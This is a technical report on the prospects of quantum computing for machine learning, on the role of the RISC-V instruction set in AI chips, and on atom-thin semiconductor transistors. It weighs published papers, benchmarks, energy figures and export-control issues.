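In April 2026, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues published *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, which describes a way to query classical data in superposition without QRAM. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, takes in one random piece of data at a time, uses it to adjust the qubits slightly, and then discards it. They prove that a very small quantum computer can learn from data this way in cases where an ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory. The advantage is in memory, and an ordinary computer with enough memory may well be faster.

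### Building a query from random samples

In the four-value search described earlier, the program called a function that flips the sign of the amplitude for 10. Suppose the machine has no such function and instead receives a stream of random examples. Each example gives one of the four values and whether it is marked. Whenever the marked value appears, the machine rotates the phase of that value's amplitude by a small angle. In 400 examples the marked value should appear about 100 times, so each rotation should be 1.8 degrees to give a total of about 180 degrees, which is the same as a sign flip.

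The result is only approximate. The marked value might appear 92 times or 108 times, which would make the total rotation about 166 or 194 degrees. With N possible values, getting the error of one query down to ε takes about N ÷ ε samples. The next query needs fresh samples, and a program that makes Q queries must keep the error of each one to ε ÷ Q. The total is therefore

samples ≈ N × Q² ÷ ε

Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the Q² scaling. The method is therefore useless for Grover's algorithm, which makes about √N queries and would need more than N² samples. An ordinary program could watch the stream and find the marked value after about N samples.

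### Why the classical machine needs so much memory

The memory proof uses problems in which the useful information is scattered over blocks of about N noisy samples, so that a machine has to combine what it saw in one block with what it sees in the next. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from block to block, and M samples contain about M ÷ N blocks. If a classical program must learn C facts to solve the problem, then

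S × M ÷ N ≥ C

If the classical machine gets as many samples as the quantum machine, about N × Q², the bound becomes S ≥ C ÷ Q². For Grover's search, C and Q² are both about N, so the bound requires practically no memory. The quantum machine has a large advantage only when it needs far fewer queries than the square root of C. One such problem is Forrelation, which asks how closely one function matches the Fourier transform of another. A quantum program needs only a few queries, while a classical one needs nearly N, so its memory must also be nearly N.

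Most claims of quantum advantage depend on the unproven assumption that some problem is hard for classical computers. This proof needs no such assumption, and it holds even if the classical computer has unlimited time to process each sample.

### The classification theorem

The theorem for classification covers a simple linear model. To decide whether a film review is positive, the model gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the review. Training chooses the list of weights w that minimises

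‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here X is a table with a row for each review and a column for each word, y lists the correct labels as +1 or −1, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Finding the weights w means solving linear equations, so the quantum computer uses a successor to HHL to prepare a state whose amplitudes are the weights. It prepares this state many times and measures it in randomly chosen ways. An ordinary computer can then use the measurement results to predict the label of a new review without having the full list of weights.

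For N examples with D features each, the quantum machine needs about N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its number of qubits grows only as a power of log D. With the same number of samples, a classical machine with memory smaller than about D^0.99 can barely do better than guessing. If the training data keep changing while the right answers stay the same, the number of samples a classical machine that small needs grows faster than any fixed power of N.

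The data must meet several conditions:

- Every row and column of X has few nonzero entries. A review may contain only a few of the words, and a word may appear in only a few reviews, so common words have to be removed.
- The equations are well-conditioned once the penalty λ is included.
- The new example isn't too close to the boundary between the two classes.
- The linear model fits the training labels at least slightly.

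A similar theorem covers dimension reduction, which summarises each example by its position along the direction in which the data vary most. The theorem requires a rough initial guess at that direction and data that vary clearly more along it than along any other.

The theorem's quantum result applies to every dataset that meets the conditions. Its classical result uses specially constructed hard datasets to show that no small classical program can handle every such dataset, though a small program might still handle film reviews well.

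Zhao and colleagues also accept that a classical machine with memory proportional to N needs a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. The theorems don't cover deep networks either. One of the researchers writes in a Quantum Frontiers blog post, *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

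### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues examined how much memory the method might save on real data, using film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and gene activity measurements from about 68,000 blood cells. They report that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical methods that store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers.

No quantum computer took part, and nobody simulated the quantum circuits either, since 60 qubits are too many to simulate. The researchers solved the same linear problems on ordinary computers, relying on their proof that the quantum method would reach the same answers with enough samples. They calculated its size from a formula, which for classification is

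qubits = 2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 3

with each logarithm rounded up. The number s is the most nonzero entries in any row or column. For 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words and s = 1,000, this gives 49 qubits. Doubling the numbers of reviews and words adds only two more.

Several of the classical methods keep a compressed model and update it as data arrive. Two of them also keep exact weights for the most informative words, which improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes but by no more than 0.2 points at the largest sizes tested. The gap in memory therefore seems real for general-purpose methods of this kind, although the researchers didn't try methods designed for each dataset.

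However, these amounts of classical memory are tiny by modern standards. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 MB at four bytes each, and 10,000 times 60 is 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 MB. A single B200 has 192 GB. To reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the 60 logical qubits would need about 26,000 physical qubits if they improved with size as Quantinuum's do, and over 300,000 if they improved as Google's do.

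The blog post also says that a machine with 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical computer built from every atom in the observable universe, but only with a dataset and a processing time on the scale of the universe.

Four of the paper's seven researchers list an affiliation with Google Quantum AI, and two list the quantum computing company Oratomic. One of those two, Hsin-Yuan Huang, is Oratomic's chief technology officer, according to Pasadena Now. These affiliations don't affect the proofs, but they are a reason for some caution about predictions of how soon the method will be useful. Three of the seven had warned in *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) that apparent quantum advantages in data analysis can be deceptive.

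### How long the data would take to stream

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) gives the most detailed practical criticism so far. Changing the phase of one amplitude requires an operation that depends on every qubit in the address. When Markidis translated 1,024 samples into gates for nine qubits, the circuit needed about 1.04 million two-qubit gates, or roughly 1,000 per sample.

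That translation assumed qubits in a line that interact only with their neighbours. A better design on a more connected machine might need as few as 50 gates in sequence, though this is an optimistic guess. The table shows the time to stream each dataset once, assuming 25 microseconds per logical gate, as on the superconducting machines described earlier.

| Samples | 1,000 gates per sample | 50 gates per sample |
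|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 billion | 290 days | 14 days |
| 1 trillion | 790 years | 40 years |

With a condition number of 10, the classification method makes at least about 100 queries. For 50,000 reviews and a total error of 10%, the sample formula gives 50,000 × 100² ÷ 0.1 = 5 billion samples, or 100,000 passes through the data. At 50 gates per sample, that takes 250 billion operations, 250 times IBM's target for 2033, and lasts 72 days. The qubits would have to keep their state throughout, and the machine would have to repeat the whole process to collect enough measurements.

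Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a review very close to the boundary, with a margin of 10⁻⁴, requires about 10⁸ passes. Even at one minute per pass, this would take about 200 years. The ordinary streaming methods came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes, and a B200 can read 240 MB a hundred times in 3 milliseconds.

These formulas describe the worst case, and a classifier can be right even when its queries are only approximate. Markidis found some support for this in a simulated test with DNA. The program had to match each of 32 short sequences to another with the same ancestor, based on how often each four-letter fragment occurred. It was right 99% of the time with 8,192 samples, half the number of fragments in the data, although its similarity scores still contained errors. Zhao and colleagues also note that many of the operations could run in parallel. They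 leave a simulation of the complete circuits to future work.

Merging repeated updates before the run cut the gate count in Markidis's test from 1.04 million to 398,000. But an ordinary computer then has to store a summary of the data, so the method loses its proven memory advantage. Keeping that advantage requires a quantum computer that accepts new data during a calculation. Today's machines mostly run programs prepared in advance, and Markidis concludes that the method isn't practical on them.

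The method would be most useful for data too large to store. The blog post suggests particle colliders, since the Large Hadron Collider produces petabytes an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But a quantum computer that takes 50 gates of 25 microseconds per sample can handle only 800 samples a second. At a kilobyte each, that is 25 terabytes a year, which fits on a couple of hard drives. At these speeds, an ordinary computer could store any stream slow enough for the quantum computer to process.

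Another drawback of quantum memory is that reading it destroys what it holds. In *Four Ways to Stream*, Voronova (2026) studies a machine that stores a long string of bits in a few qubits and must later determine whether certain pairs of bits are equal. A small quantum state is enough to answer one such request. Voronova proves that answering several requests from a single stored state takes a number of qubits proportional to the number of requests, up to about the square root of the string's length. If the data keep arriving, the machine can rebuild its state between requests and still use only a few qubits. On some other streaming problems, such as telling long loops in a network from loops twice as long, quantum memory gives no exponential saving.

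### Trained quantum circuits

Another way to avoid loading a large dataset is to train the quantum circuit itself, much as one trains a neural network. *When Quantum Meets AI* (Hur, 2026) describes the usual design. The quantum computer encodes one example in its qubits, typically as rotation angles, and applies gates with adjustable angles. It measures the qubits to get a prediction, and an ordinary computer then changes the gate angles to reduce the error. Researchers call this a variational circuit or a quantum neural network. A related method, the quantum kernel, uses a fixed circuit to measure how similar two examples are. An ordinary algorithm then classifies the examples from these similarities.

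Training a circuit requires a measurable slope, which is the change in the error when an angle changes. Suppose a circuit's score is the probability that all n qubits come out as 0, and each qubit has one adjustable angle θ. A single qubit gives 0 with probability cos²(θ/2), which averages ½ over all angles. The score for random starting angles therefore averages 1/2ⁿ, and its slope is about as small. With 50 qubits, a machine that ran the circuit a million times a second would take about 36 years on average to produce the all-zero result once, so its measurements would not show which way to turn the angles.

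Such a flat region is called a barren plateau. Deep circuits with random angles usually have one whatever they measure, because they spread the state over 2ⁿ amplitudes and changing one angle hardly affects the average result.

Trainable circuits, which avoid the plateau, tend not to need a quantum computer. A shallow circuit measured one qubit at a time can avoid it, but each result then depends on only a few nearby qubits, which an ordinary computer can simulate separately. If ten qubits affect a result, the computer has to track only 1,024 amplitudes. Other remedies restrict the circuit with symmetries or special structure, which often makes it easy to simulate too.

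This pattern is common but hasn't been proved for every circuit. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, note that researchers have proved and demonstrated that some trainable quantum models can generate data that classical ones can't. Good starting angles may also help, since a plateau affects a circuit less if training starts elsewhere.

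### Tests on cancer data

Leither, Lubinski and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data*, used such a starting method. They trained a circuit with four qubits, used its angles to start one with six, and continued up to ten. They compared the results with those of ordinary neural networks whose design a program had optimised. The seven datasets covered cell measurements from breast tumours, gene activity in three kinds of cancer, and three sets of medical images.

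The quantum and classical models were about equally accurate on new examples in most cases, and the researchers found no evidence of a quantum advantage. A failure to train can't explain this, because every quantum model they analysed learned its training examples perfectly. The researchers work for Cascade Quantum, which is developing the quantum software they tested, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

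The test could show only whether quantum models learn better from the same examples. Ten qubits are easy to simulate, and all the quantum models ran on ordinary computers, so the test couldn't show a gain in speed.

Leither and colleagues also estimated how many qubits it would take to classify every example in each dataset correctly. They take 50 qubits as the point where simulation becomes hard. The tumour measurements needed about 15 and the gene data 16 to 21. Some image sets came close to 50 or exceeded it, but one set's estimate fell from 66 to 27 when an ordinary neural network processed the images first.

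The low numbers for the gene data probably reflect the small number of patients more than the biology. Random codes for n patients need roughly 2 × log₂ n bits before they are all likely to differ. That is 19 bits for the 671 patients in the largest gene dataset and 16 for the 260 in the smallest, compared with measured values of 20 and 17. Larger datasets might therefore look more promising by this estimate without being better suited to a quantum computer.

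### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a much clearer advantage when the data are quantum states, such as those from a quantum sensor or a simulated material. An ordinary computer can work only with measurements of such a state, and each measurement destroys most of the information in it. Tomašev and colleagues cite proven exponential advantages for this kind of data that no amount of classical computing can overcome, although many of them concern artificial problems.

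*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies whether one of these advantages would survive the errors of current hardware. In the task, all the amplitudes of a state have the same size, but some are negative. A hidden rule pairs them by flipping certain bits. If the rule flips the first and third bits, for example, 000 is paired with 101. The learner has to work out the rule from labelled examples, then name one pair in a new state and say whether its two amplitudes have the same sign.

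A quantum computer that has learned the rule can make the two amplitudes in each pair interfere and, if no errors occur, get an answer from a single copy of the state. The competing method must measure every state in a fixed way before it learns the rule. Its measurements therefore can't be chosen to suit the pairs that will matter, out of the many possible ones, and it needs exponentially many copies to do as well.

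Errors make the quantum computer less accurate, which lowers the accuracy the competing method has to match. Danaci and colleagues still found a large gap at 30 to 40 qubits, where measuring first, at one microsecond per copy, would take months or even years to match the noisy quantum computer. They assumed two-qubit gates with 99 to 99.9% accuracy, which existing machines can achieve. They simulated up to 22 qubits and used a formula to extend the results to larger sizes, but did not run the task on hardware. They also call the task contrived.

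This makes a near-term demonstration quite plausible, but it would have little effect on mainstream AI. Text, images and computer code are classical data, so a language model has no quantum states to learn from.

### Quantum computers as a source of training data

A quantum computer could still help a classical AI model by producing training data for it. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that classical models trained partly on data from quantum computers can solve problems that classical computation alone cannot.

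Chemistry and materials science are the obvious places to try this. Researchers already train neural networks on energies calculated by conventional methods, so that the networks can predict the energy of a molecule or crystal from the positions of its atoms. Those methods are approximate and can be unreliable when electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could calculate some of the difficult cases more accurately, and a neural network trained on the results could then make fast predictions for similar materials. The quantum calculation's inputs and outputs are both short, so loading and readout are much smaller problems than in the methods above.

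A quantum computer could produce relatively few training examples. If a calculation of a billion logical operations takes seven hours, one machine could complete roughly 1,250 a year, and many would need repeated runs. Conventional training sets can contain millions of examples. The quantum results would therefore be most useful for checking a model trained on data from conventional methods, or for correcting it where those methods fail. Training would still run on GPUs or similar chips.

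## What RISC-V changes in AI chips

RISC-V is the only one of the three candidates already in mass production, and many AI accelerators contain small RISC-V processors. How much it could help AI depends on how much the instruction set affects a chip's speed, energy use and price.

### One instruction from fetch to result

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, which are small storage slots next to its arithmetic units. RISC-V has 32 of them, named x0 to x31. The instruction "add x5, x6, x7" adds the contents of x6 and x7 and puts the sum in x5. In memory this instruction is a 32-bit number. Seven of the bits, the opcode, identify a group of instructions, ten more pick out addition within the group, and each of the three registers takes five. The processor handles it in five steps:

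1. It fetches the 32 bits from a small on-chip memory.
2. It decodes them, which means splitting them into fields and switching on the adder instead of, say, the multiplier.
3. It reads the numbers in x6 and x7.
4. The adder adds them.
5. The processor writes the sum into x5.

Fast processors work on many instructions at once and reorder them, so that one instruction waiting for data doesn't hold up the rest. Managing instructions this way can take far more energy than the arithmetic. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2023) says one instruction on an Arm processor core takes about 250 picojoules. Adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.032 picojoules.

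The instruction set fixes only what the 32 bits mean, and the rest is up to the chip's designers.

### The base set and its extensions

The compulsory part of RISC-V has only about 40 instructions, for adding, comparing, reading and writing memory, and jumping to another part of the program. Everything else, even multiplication, is an optional extension. The 2019 nanotube processor used just 31 of the compulsory instructions.

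One RISC-V extension gives common instructions a shorter, 16-bit form. *The Renewed Case for the Reduced Instruction Set Computer* (2016) found that RISC-V programs fetched 23% more bytes than x86 programs when they didn't use the short forms and 8% fewer when they did.

The vector extension matters more for AI. It adds 32 longer registers that each hold several numbers, and one instruction can work on all the numbers in a register. Chip designers choose the length of the registers. According to ServeTheHome, the same program can run on anything from a 32-bit embedded chip to a 2,048-bit AI accelerator. This works because the program checks, on each pass, how many numbers the chip can take. To add 1,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, a chip with 128-bit registers takes four pairs at a time and makes 250 passes. A chip with 1,024-bit registers runs the same program in 32 passes.

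RISC-V also sets aside two opcodes for instructions that a designer invents. An instruction that names three registers uses 15 of the 25 bits after the opcode, and the other ten allow 1,024 different instructions per opcode. *RISC-V and machine learning* (2026), a survey, describes a tool called MARVEL that generates custom instructions for a given class of models. On small AI applications, these instructions doubled the speed and halved the energy use.

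### Matrix extensions

The most useful instruction for neural networks multiplies two small matrices. RISC-V groups have been working on three ways to add it, and *CUTEv2* (2026) compares them with existing designs from other companies.

| Extension | Where the matrices sit | Similar design |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated (IME) | In the existing vector registers | IBM's MMA |
| Vector (VME) | Results go into new registers | Arm's SME |
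| Attached (AME) | In new matrix registers with their own path to memory | Intel's AMX |

Reusing the vector registers needs the least new hardware, but their size limits how much work one instruction can do. Still, SemiWiki describes a proposal in which one instruction multiplies a vector by eight others. With 1,024-bit registers and eight-bit numbers, each vector holds 128 numbers, so the instruction does 1,024 multiplications and additions.

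None of the three extensions appears to be an official standard yet, whereas Intel has sold chips with an equivalent since 2023. A specification needs approval from RISC-V International's technical steering committee and then from its board (*RISC-V Specs Under Development*). The group working on AME approved a package of instructions by 17 votes to 1 in September 2025, but in December RISC-V International reported a "strategic pivot" in the extension. The charter for VME was on the steering committee's agenda in February 2026. *Integrated matrix extension* (Moreira, 2026) proposed adding a first full draft of IME to the manual.

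### Instruction sets on ordinary processors

People often attribute Arm's low power use to its simple, regular instructions, and the same argument would apply to RISC-V. x86 instructions vary from 1 to about 16 bytes, and some do several things at once, so decoding them takes more circuitry.

In *Power Struggles*, Blem, Menon and Sankaralingam (2013) tested the idea on two Arm and two x86 processors. They ran 26 mobile, desktop and server programs with the same compiler and operating system, and corrected for differences in manufacturing. The number of clock cycles differed between processors by up to 2.5 times on average. But the programs needed about the same number and mix of instructions on Arm and x86, and the differences in speed and energy came from the circuit designs. An x86 processor splits its complex instructions into simple internal steps, and compilers mostly pick the simple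 instructions anyway.

Two years later, *ISA Wars* (Blem, Menon and colleagues, 2015) added three more processors and reached the same conclusion. One of the three was a Chinese Loongson chip that used MIPS, an older instruction set much like RISC-V.

These studies didn't include RISC-V. Their programs also ran on a single core and used hardly any vector instructions, let alone matrix ones. According to the 2015 study, an instruction set still matters when it supports special hardware such as accelerators. For AI, then, the simplicity of the basic instructions is probably irrelevant, and the amount of arithmetic one instruction can start matters instead.

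### The most that better instructions could save

According to Dally's talk, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode one instruction and read its operands, whatever the instruction does. The last column of the table below divides the total energy by the energy of the arithmetic alone, which gives the gain in efficiency if those 30 picojoules were eliminated.

| One instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | With overhead | Best-case gain |
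|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add, 16-bit | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 21-fold |
| Four multiplies and adds, 16-bit | 8 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 6-fold |
| 4 × 4 matrix product, 16-bit | 128 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 1.27-fold |
| 8 × 8 matrix product, 8-bit | 1,024 | 160 pJ | 190 pJ | 1.19-fold |

The energies are for an old 45 nm process, but the ratios should be roughly right for newer ones. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit*, call the overhead of the matrix instructions "negligible". That slightly understates an overhead of a fifth of the energy, but there isn't much left to save.

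RISC-V couldn't get all of the 1.27-fold gain either. A RISC-V chip also has to fetch and decode its instructions, and any chip has to bring the numbers to the arithmetic units. The table also leaves out most of the energy an accelerator spends on moving data. If the matrix instructions account for half of a chip's energy, removing their overhead makes the whole chip only 1.12 times as efficient:

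1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.27) ≈ 1.12

Better instructions made AI chips much faster in the past. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) breaks down a 5,000-fold rise in the peak inference speed of Nvidia's chips over 12 years. Smaller number formats contributed a factor of about 32, complex instructions 12.5, better manufacturing 3, skipping zeros 2 and larger chips 2. Nvidia got its 12.5-fold gain with a proprietary instruction set. A company building on RISC-V can add similar instructions, but they would mostly help it catch up with Nvidia.

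Larger operations can still help. *Virgo* (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compares four simulated GPU designs. Three imitate successive generations of Nvidia's matrix units. In the fourth, also called Virgo, several cores share one large matrix unit that handles larger operations. On a large matrix multiplication, Virgo executed 8% as many instructions as the design based on Nvidia's H100 generation and used 32.5% less energy, not counting what the chip draws when idle.

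That makes Virgo 1.48 times as efficient, which is more than the table allows. This is partly because Virgo also reads its on-chip memory less often and keeps partial sums out of the registers. The research cores are probably also less efficient than Nvidia's, which leaves more to save. RISC-V doesn't explain the gain, because all four designs use the same RISC-V-based core. Virgo doesn't need a matrix instruction, since the core starts the matrix unit with ordinary writes to certain memory addresses and the unit then runs by itself.

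### Control cores and host processors

Like Virgo's cores, most RISC-V processors in AI systems control other hardware. Nvidia said in 2024 that each of its chips contained 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, for tasks such as security and power management. Meta's in-house accelerator has two RISC-V cores in each processing element. Tenstorrent, which builds AI accelerators around RISC-V, puts five small RISC-V cores beside each matrix engine to move data and issue commands. Separate circuits do most of the matrix arithmetic in all three companies' chips.

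The chip designer SiFive sells cores for this purpose. Jon Peddie Research's *SiFive makes the case for RISC-V as the control layer* (2026) explains SiFive's reasoning. Fixed control circuits are hard to change when algorithms change, and leaving the work to the server's main processor adds delay. A small programmable core next to the accelerator avoids both problems and can also do leftover calculations. Google's data centres already use one of SiFive's designs as a host for AI computing. Even so, Jon Peddie Research thinks what the processor does and how well it fits into the system matter much more than the instruction set.

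RISC-V is less established as the host, the main processor that prepares data and hands work to the GPUs. In August 2026 SiFive introduced BigSky, a development server with 32 cores running at 2 billion cycles per second, 256 GB of memory and enough fast connections for GPUs. Lilly (2026), in *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*, reports that it runs the standard business versions of Linux from Canonical and Red Hat. Li (2026), in *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers with CUDA, Nvidia links*, says it is meant to let cloud companies and software vendors port and tune their programs before production chips arrive.

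CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program Nvidia's GPUs, previously required an x86 or Arm host processor. Nvidia announced in 2025 that CUDA would also support RISC-V hosts. This lets a RISC-V processor launch work on an Nvidia GPU, but it doesn't let a RISC-V accelerator run CUDA programs. Using a RISC-V host with AMD's GPUs requires a version of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, that works on RISC-V.

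NextSilicon plans faster RISC-V host processors for servers, in 64-core and 128-core versions, with volume production in early 2028, according to ServerNews' *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС* (2026). Each core has four 128-bit vector units and runs at 3.4 GHz. On paper, the 128-core version would roughly match Nvidia's Grace, a 144-core Arm processor already on sale.

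Some companies also run AI models on RISC-V processors alone. In *V Questions with… RISC-V HPC Heavyweights Doug Norton and Dr. Nick Brown*, De Vile (2026) mentions that Alibaba's research academy has run a 27-billion-weight model this way, without a GPU.

### A RISC-V server against x86 and Arm

In *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*, Venieri, Madella and colleagues (2026) compared the SG2044, a 64-core server chip from the Chinese company Sophgo, with a two-processor Intel Xeon server and Nvidia's Grace. They call the SG2044 the most powerful general-purpose RISC-V processor on the market. Other RISC-V chips are much slower. In a single-core test, *Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?* (2025) found that the closest rival reached half the SG2044's speed on only one of five programs.

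The language model in the table is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights. Its speeds are for 64 active cores on every machine, so some cores on the two larger machines are idle.

| | SG2044 (RISC-V) | Xeon (x86) | Grace (Arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 64 | 112 | 144 |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 12 nm | Intel 7 | TSMC 4N |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 107 | 409 | 662 |
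| 64-bit operations (billion/s) | 294 | 5,210 | 2,818 |
| Prefill (tokens/s) | 65 | 427 | 340 |
| Decode (tokens/s) | 17.4 | 14.0 | 50.9 |
| Decode (tokens/joule) | 0.209 | 0.017 | 0.159 |

The RISC-V chip is 10 to 18 times slower at arithmetic, and little of that gap seems to come from its instruction set. A Grace core has four times as much vector hardware as an SG2044 core, and a Xeon core has eight times as much. Measured speed divided by maximum clock speed is higher by similar factors, 3.8 for the Grace core and 6.6 for the Xeon core. The rest of the gap comes mainly from differences in clock speed and number of cores.

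The SG2044, the RISC-V chip, was faster than the Xeon at decode and used less energy per token than either the Xeon or Grace. But decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth, and the Xeon server has nearly four times as much as the SG2044. The Xeon's slower result therefore suggests that the test program used its memory badly, perhaps because that memory is split between two processors. Going from one core to 64 made the Xeon only six times faster at decode. Its board also has to power 2 TB of memory, compared with the SG2044's 128 GB. The comparison with Grace is more encouraging for RISC-V, because the SG2044 used less energy per token despite a much older manufacturing process.

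None of these machines competes with a GPU. A B200 has about 75 times the memory bandwidth of the SG2044. But this line of RISC-V chips is improving quickly. The SG2044 has twice the memory bandwidth of the system its predecessor powered, and each core does arithmetic more than twice as fast.

### What an open specification saves

The RISC-V specification is free, but core designs based on it may not be. SiFive's designs are proprietary, and companies have to buy a licence to use them, much as they would from Arm. Companies can also design their own cores or start from free ones, such as the Vortex core that Kim and colleagues modified for Virgo.

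The direct saving from RISC-V for an AI data centre is tiny. Suppose a server has eight accelerators at $25,000 each and a $10,000 host processor whose maker pays a 5% royalty on its instruction set. Avoiding the royalty saves $500 on $210,000 of chips, or about 0.2%. Nvidia owns the instruction set its GPUs use for arithmetic, so it already pays no royalty on it.

The freedom to customise is probably worth more. Intel and AMD control x86, so a newcomer can't simply build an x86 chip, and Arm restricts what most of its customers may add. A start-up that uses RISC-V can take an existing core, an existing compiler and Linux, then focus on the matrix unit.

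If this brings in more competitors, accelerators could get cheaper. A price cut of a third would let the same budget buy 1.5 times as many, a bigger gain than anyone could get by removing instruction overhead. Such a cut is speculative, because a control core is one of the easier parts of an accelerator to obtain. Large companies are interested in RISC-V. RISC-V International's *2026-02-04 TSC Meeting* (2026) records that the RISC-V chip designers Rivos and Ventana had joined Meta and Qualcomm, though it also lists Intel as no longer a member.

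RISC-V International's *RISC V Annual Report 2025* (2026) cites a forecast that RISC-V's market penetration will grow from 2.5% in 2021 to 33.7% in 2031. Even if the forecast is right, it is weak evidence about AI computing power, because RISC-V's share can include controllers in cars as well as processors in data centres.

### Fragmentation and software

The freedom to add instructions has a cost, because a program that uses one company's custom instructions won't run on another company's chip. Matrix instructions are already going this way while the standards are unfinished:

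- SiFive has its own matrix extensions. Topper (2026), in *Add Xsfmm32a shorthand extension*, adds part of one to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools.
- SpacemiT built a proprietary matrix extension into its K1 chip, according to *The Cambrian Explosion of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication for Quantized Deep Learning Inference* (2025).
- T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, published its own version of AME, which *AME-PIM* (2026) uses.

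Early designs can also be a poor fit for later chips. *A Flexible Instruction Set Architecture for Efficient GEMMs* (2025) points out that one of SiFive's matrix instructions takes one of its inputs from only the first 128 bits of a vector register. On a chip with 1,024-bit registers, seven eighths of that register would go unused.

RISC-V International addresses this with profiles, lists of extensions that a chip must support. The current one for large processors, RVA23, dates from late 2024 and includes the vector extension. Both BigSky and NextSilicon's planned chips follow it, so ordinary Linux programs should run on either. A profile can't unify the matrix instructions until there is a standard matrix extension to include.

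Most programs only need recompiling to run on RISC-V, and the main compilers support it. The small amount of hand-tuned code that performs most AI computation is harder to move. Nvidia's H100 achieves a fraction of its rated speed about 1.7 times as high as AMD's MI300X does, mostly because AMD's software is less mature. Immature software could easily slow a new RISC-V accelerator by more than its instruction set could ever speed it up.

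### China, export controls and factories

RISC-V appeals to Chinese companies such as Sophgo, SpacemiT and T-Head because no foreign owner can withdraw it. Intel, AMD and Arm have to obey American or British export rules, but the RISC-V specification is public, and the organisation behind it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020.

This has worried some American politicians. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties asked the government to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V, and in 2024 the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the risks. Anyone could still download the existing specification under such a rule, but it could stop American engineers from working with Chinese engineers on new extensions. That might split RISC-V into two incompatible versions, which would also hurt American companies that use it.

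Manufacturing is a much tighter constraint on AI chips than the instruction set. A RISC-V accelerator needs the same advanced manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory as any other, so when those are scarce, making more RISC-V chips mostly means making fewer of other kinds. An open instruction set also gives a company little protection against losing access to manufacturing, as Sophgo's case shows. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo in 2024, after reports that a chip made for the company matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies named on it.

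## Atom-thin sheets, analog, optical, superconducting and reversible computing

Limited access to advanced factories has also led Chinese companies to try a different material. *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Shanghai company Yuanjiwei has opened a pilot line for transistors with atom-thin channels. The company hopes that by 2029 it can make chips equivalent to silicon's 5 nm generation without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the printing technology that export rules keep out of China.

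Atom-thin sheets are the main rival to carbon nanotubes for replacing silicon as the channel material in transistors. Analog, optical, superconducting and reversible computing are more radical because they change how a chip multiplies or what happens to the energy it uses.

### A channel three atoms thick

Molybdenum disulphide forms sheets about 0.7 nanometres thick, with one layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulphur. The sheets replace the silicon channels in otherwise ordinary CMOS circuits. These circuits usually use molybdenum disulphide for n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for p-type ones.

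Like nanotubes, atom-thin sheets are attractive because a short gate can easily control a thin channel. In simulations at imec, Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026, *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*) find that a single sheet still carries enough current for logic with a 4-nanometre gate, while silicon 4.5 nanometres thick needs a gate of about 12 nanometres. With gates longer than about 20 nanometres, they expect sheets to perform no better than silicon.

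The best factory result so far came in June 2026, when imec, TSMC and ASML presented transistors with a 50-nanometre pitch, 94% of which worked. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) describes the method. Earlier sheet transistors had large contacts on top of the sheet, which kept resistance low but took up space. Here the researchers etched trenches into the wafer, filled them with tungsten to make the contacts, laid the sheet over them and put the gate on top. Both the n-type and p-type transistors turn off at zero gate voltage, and the p-type ones perform almost as well as the best made in laboratories.

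A transistor counts as "working" here if its current changes more than 100,000-fold between on and off, a lenient standard that does not measure speed or how closely the transistors match. The shortest channels were 28 nanometres long, still outside the range where sheets should beat silicon. In one matched pair of n-type and p-type transistors, the channels were 650 nanometres wide, far too wide for a dense chip.

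Narrow channels are a concern because damage at a sheet's edges affects more of their current. A group from Stanford and Chalmers University of Technology has made channels only 25 nanometres wide that perform about as well as far wider ones, according to Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026). Eric Pop, a Stanford professor in the group, cautioned that this doesn't make the sheets ready to replace silicon yet.

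### A processor made of sheets

In *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* (2025), Ao, Zhou and colleagues describe the largest well-documented computer made from atom-thin sheets, which they built at Fudan University. The processor has 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors with channels 3 micrometres long. It handles 32-bit numbers one bit at a time, at 1,000 cycles per second, and it correctly added 1946 and 25.

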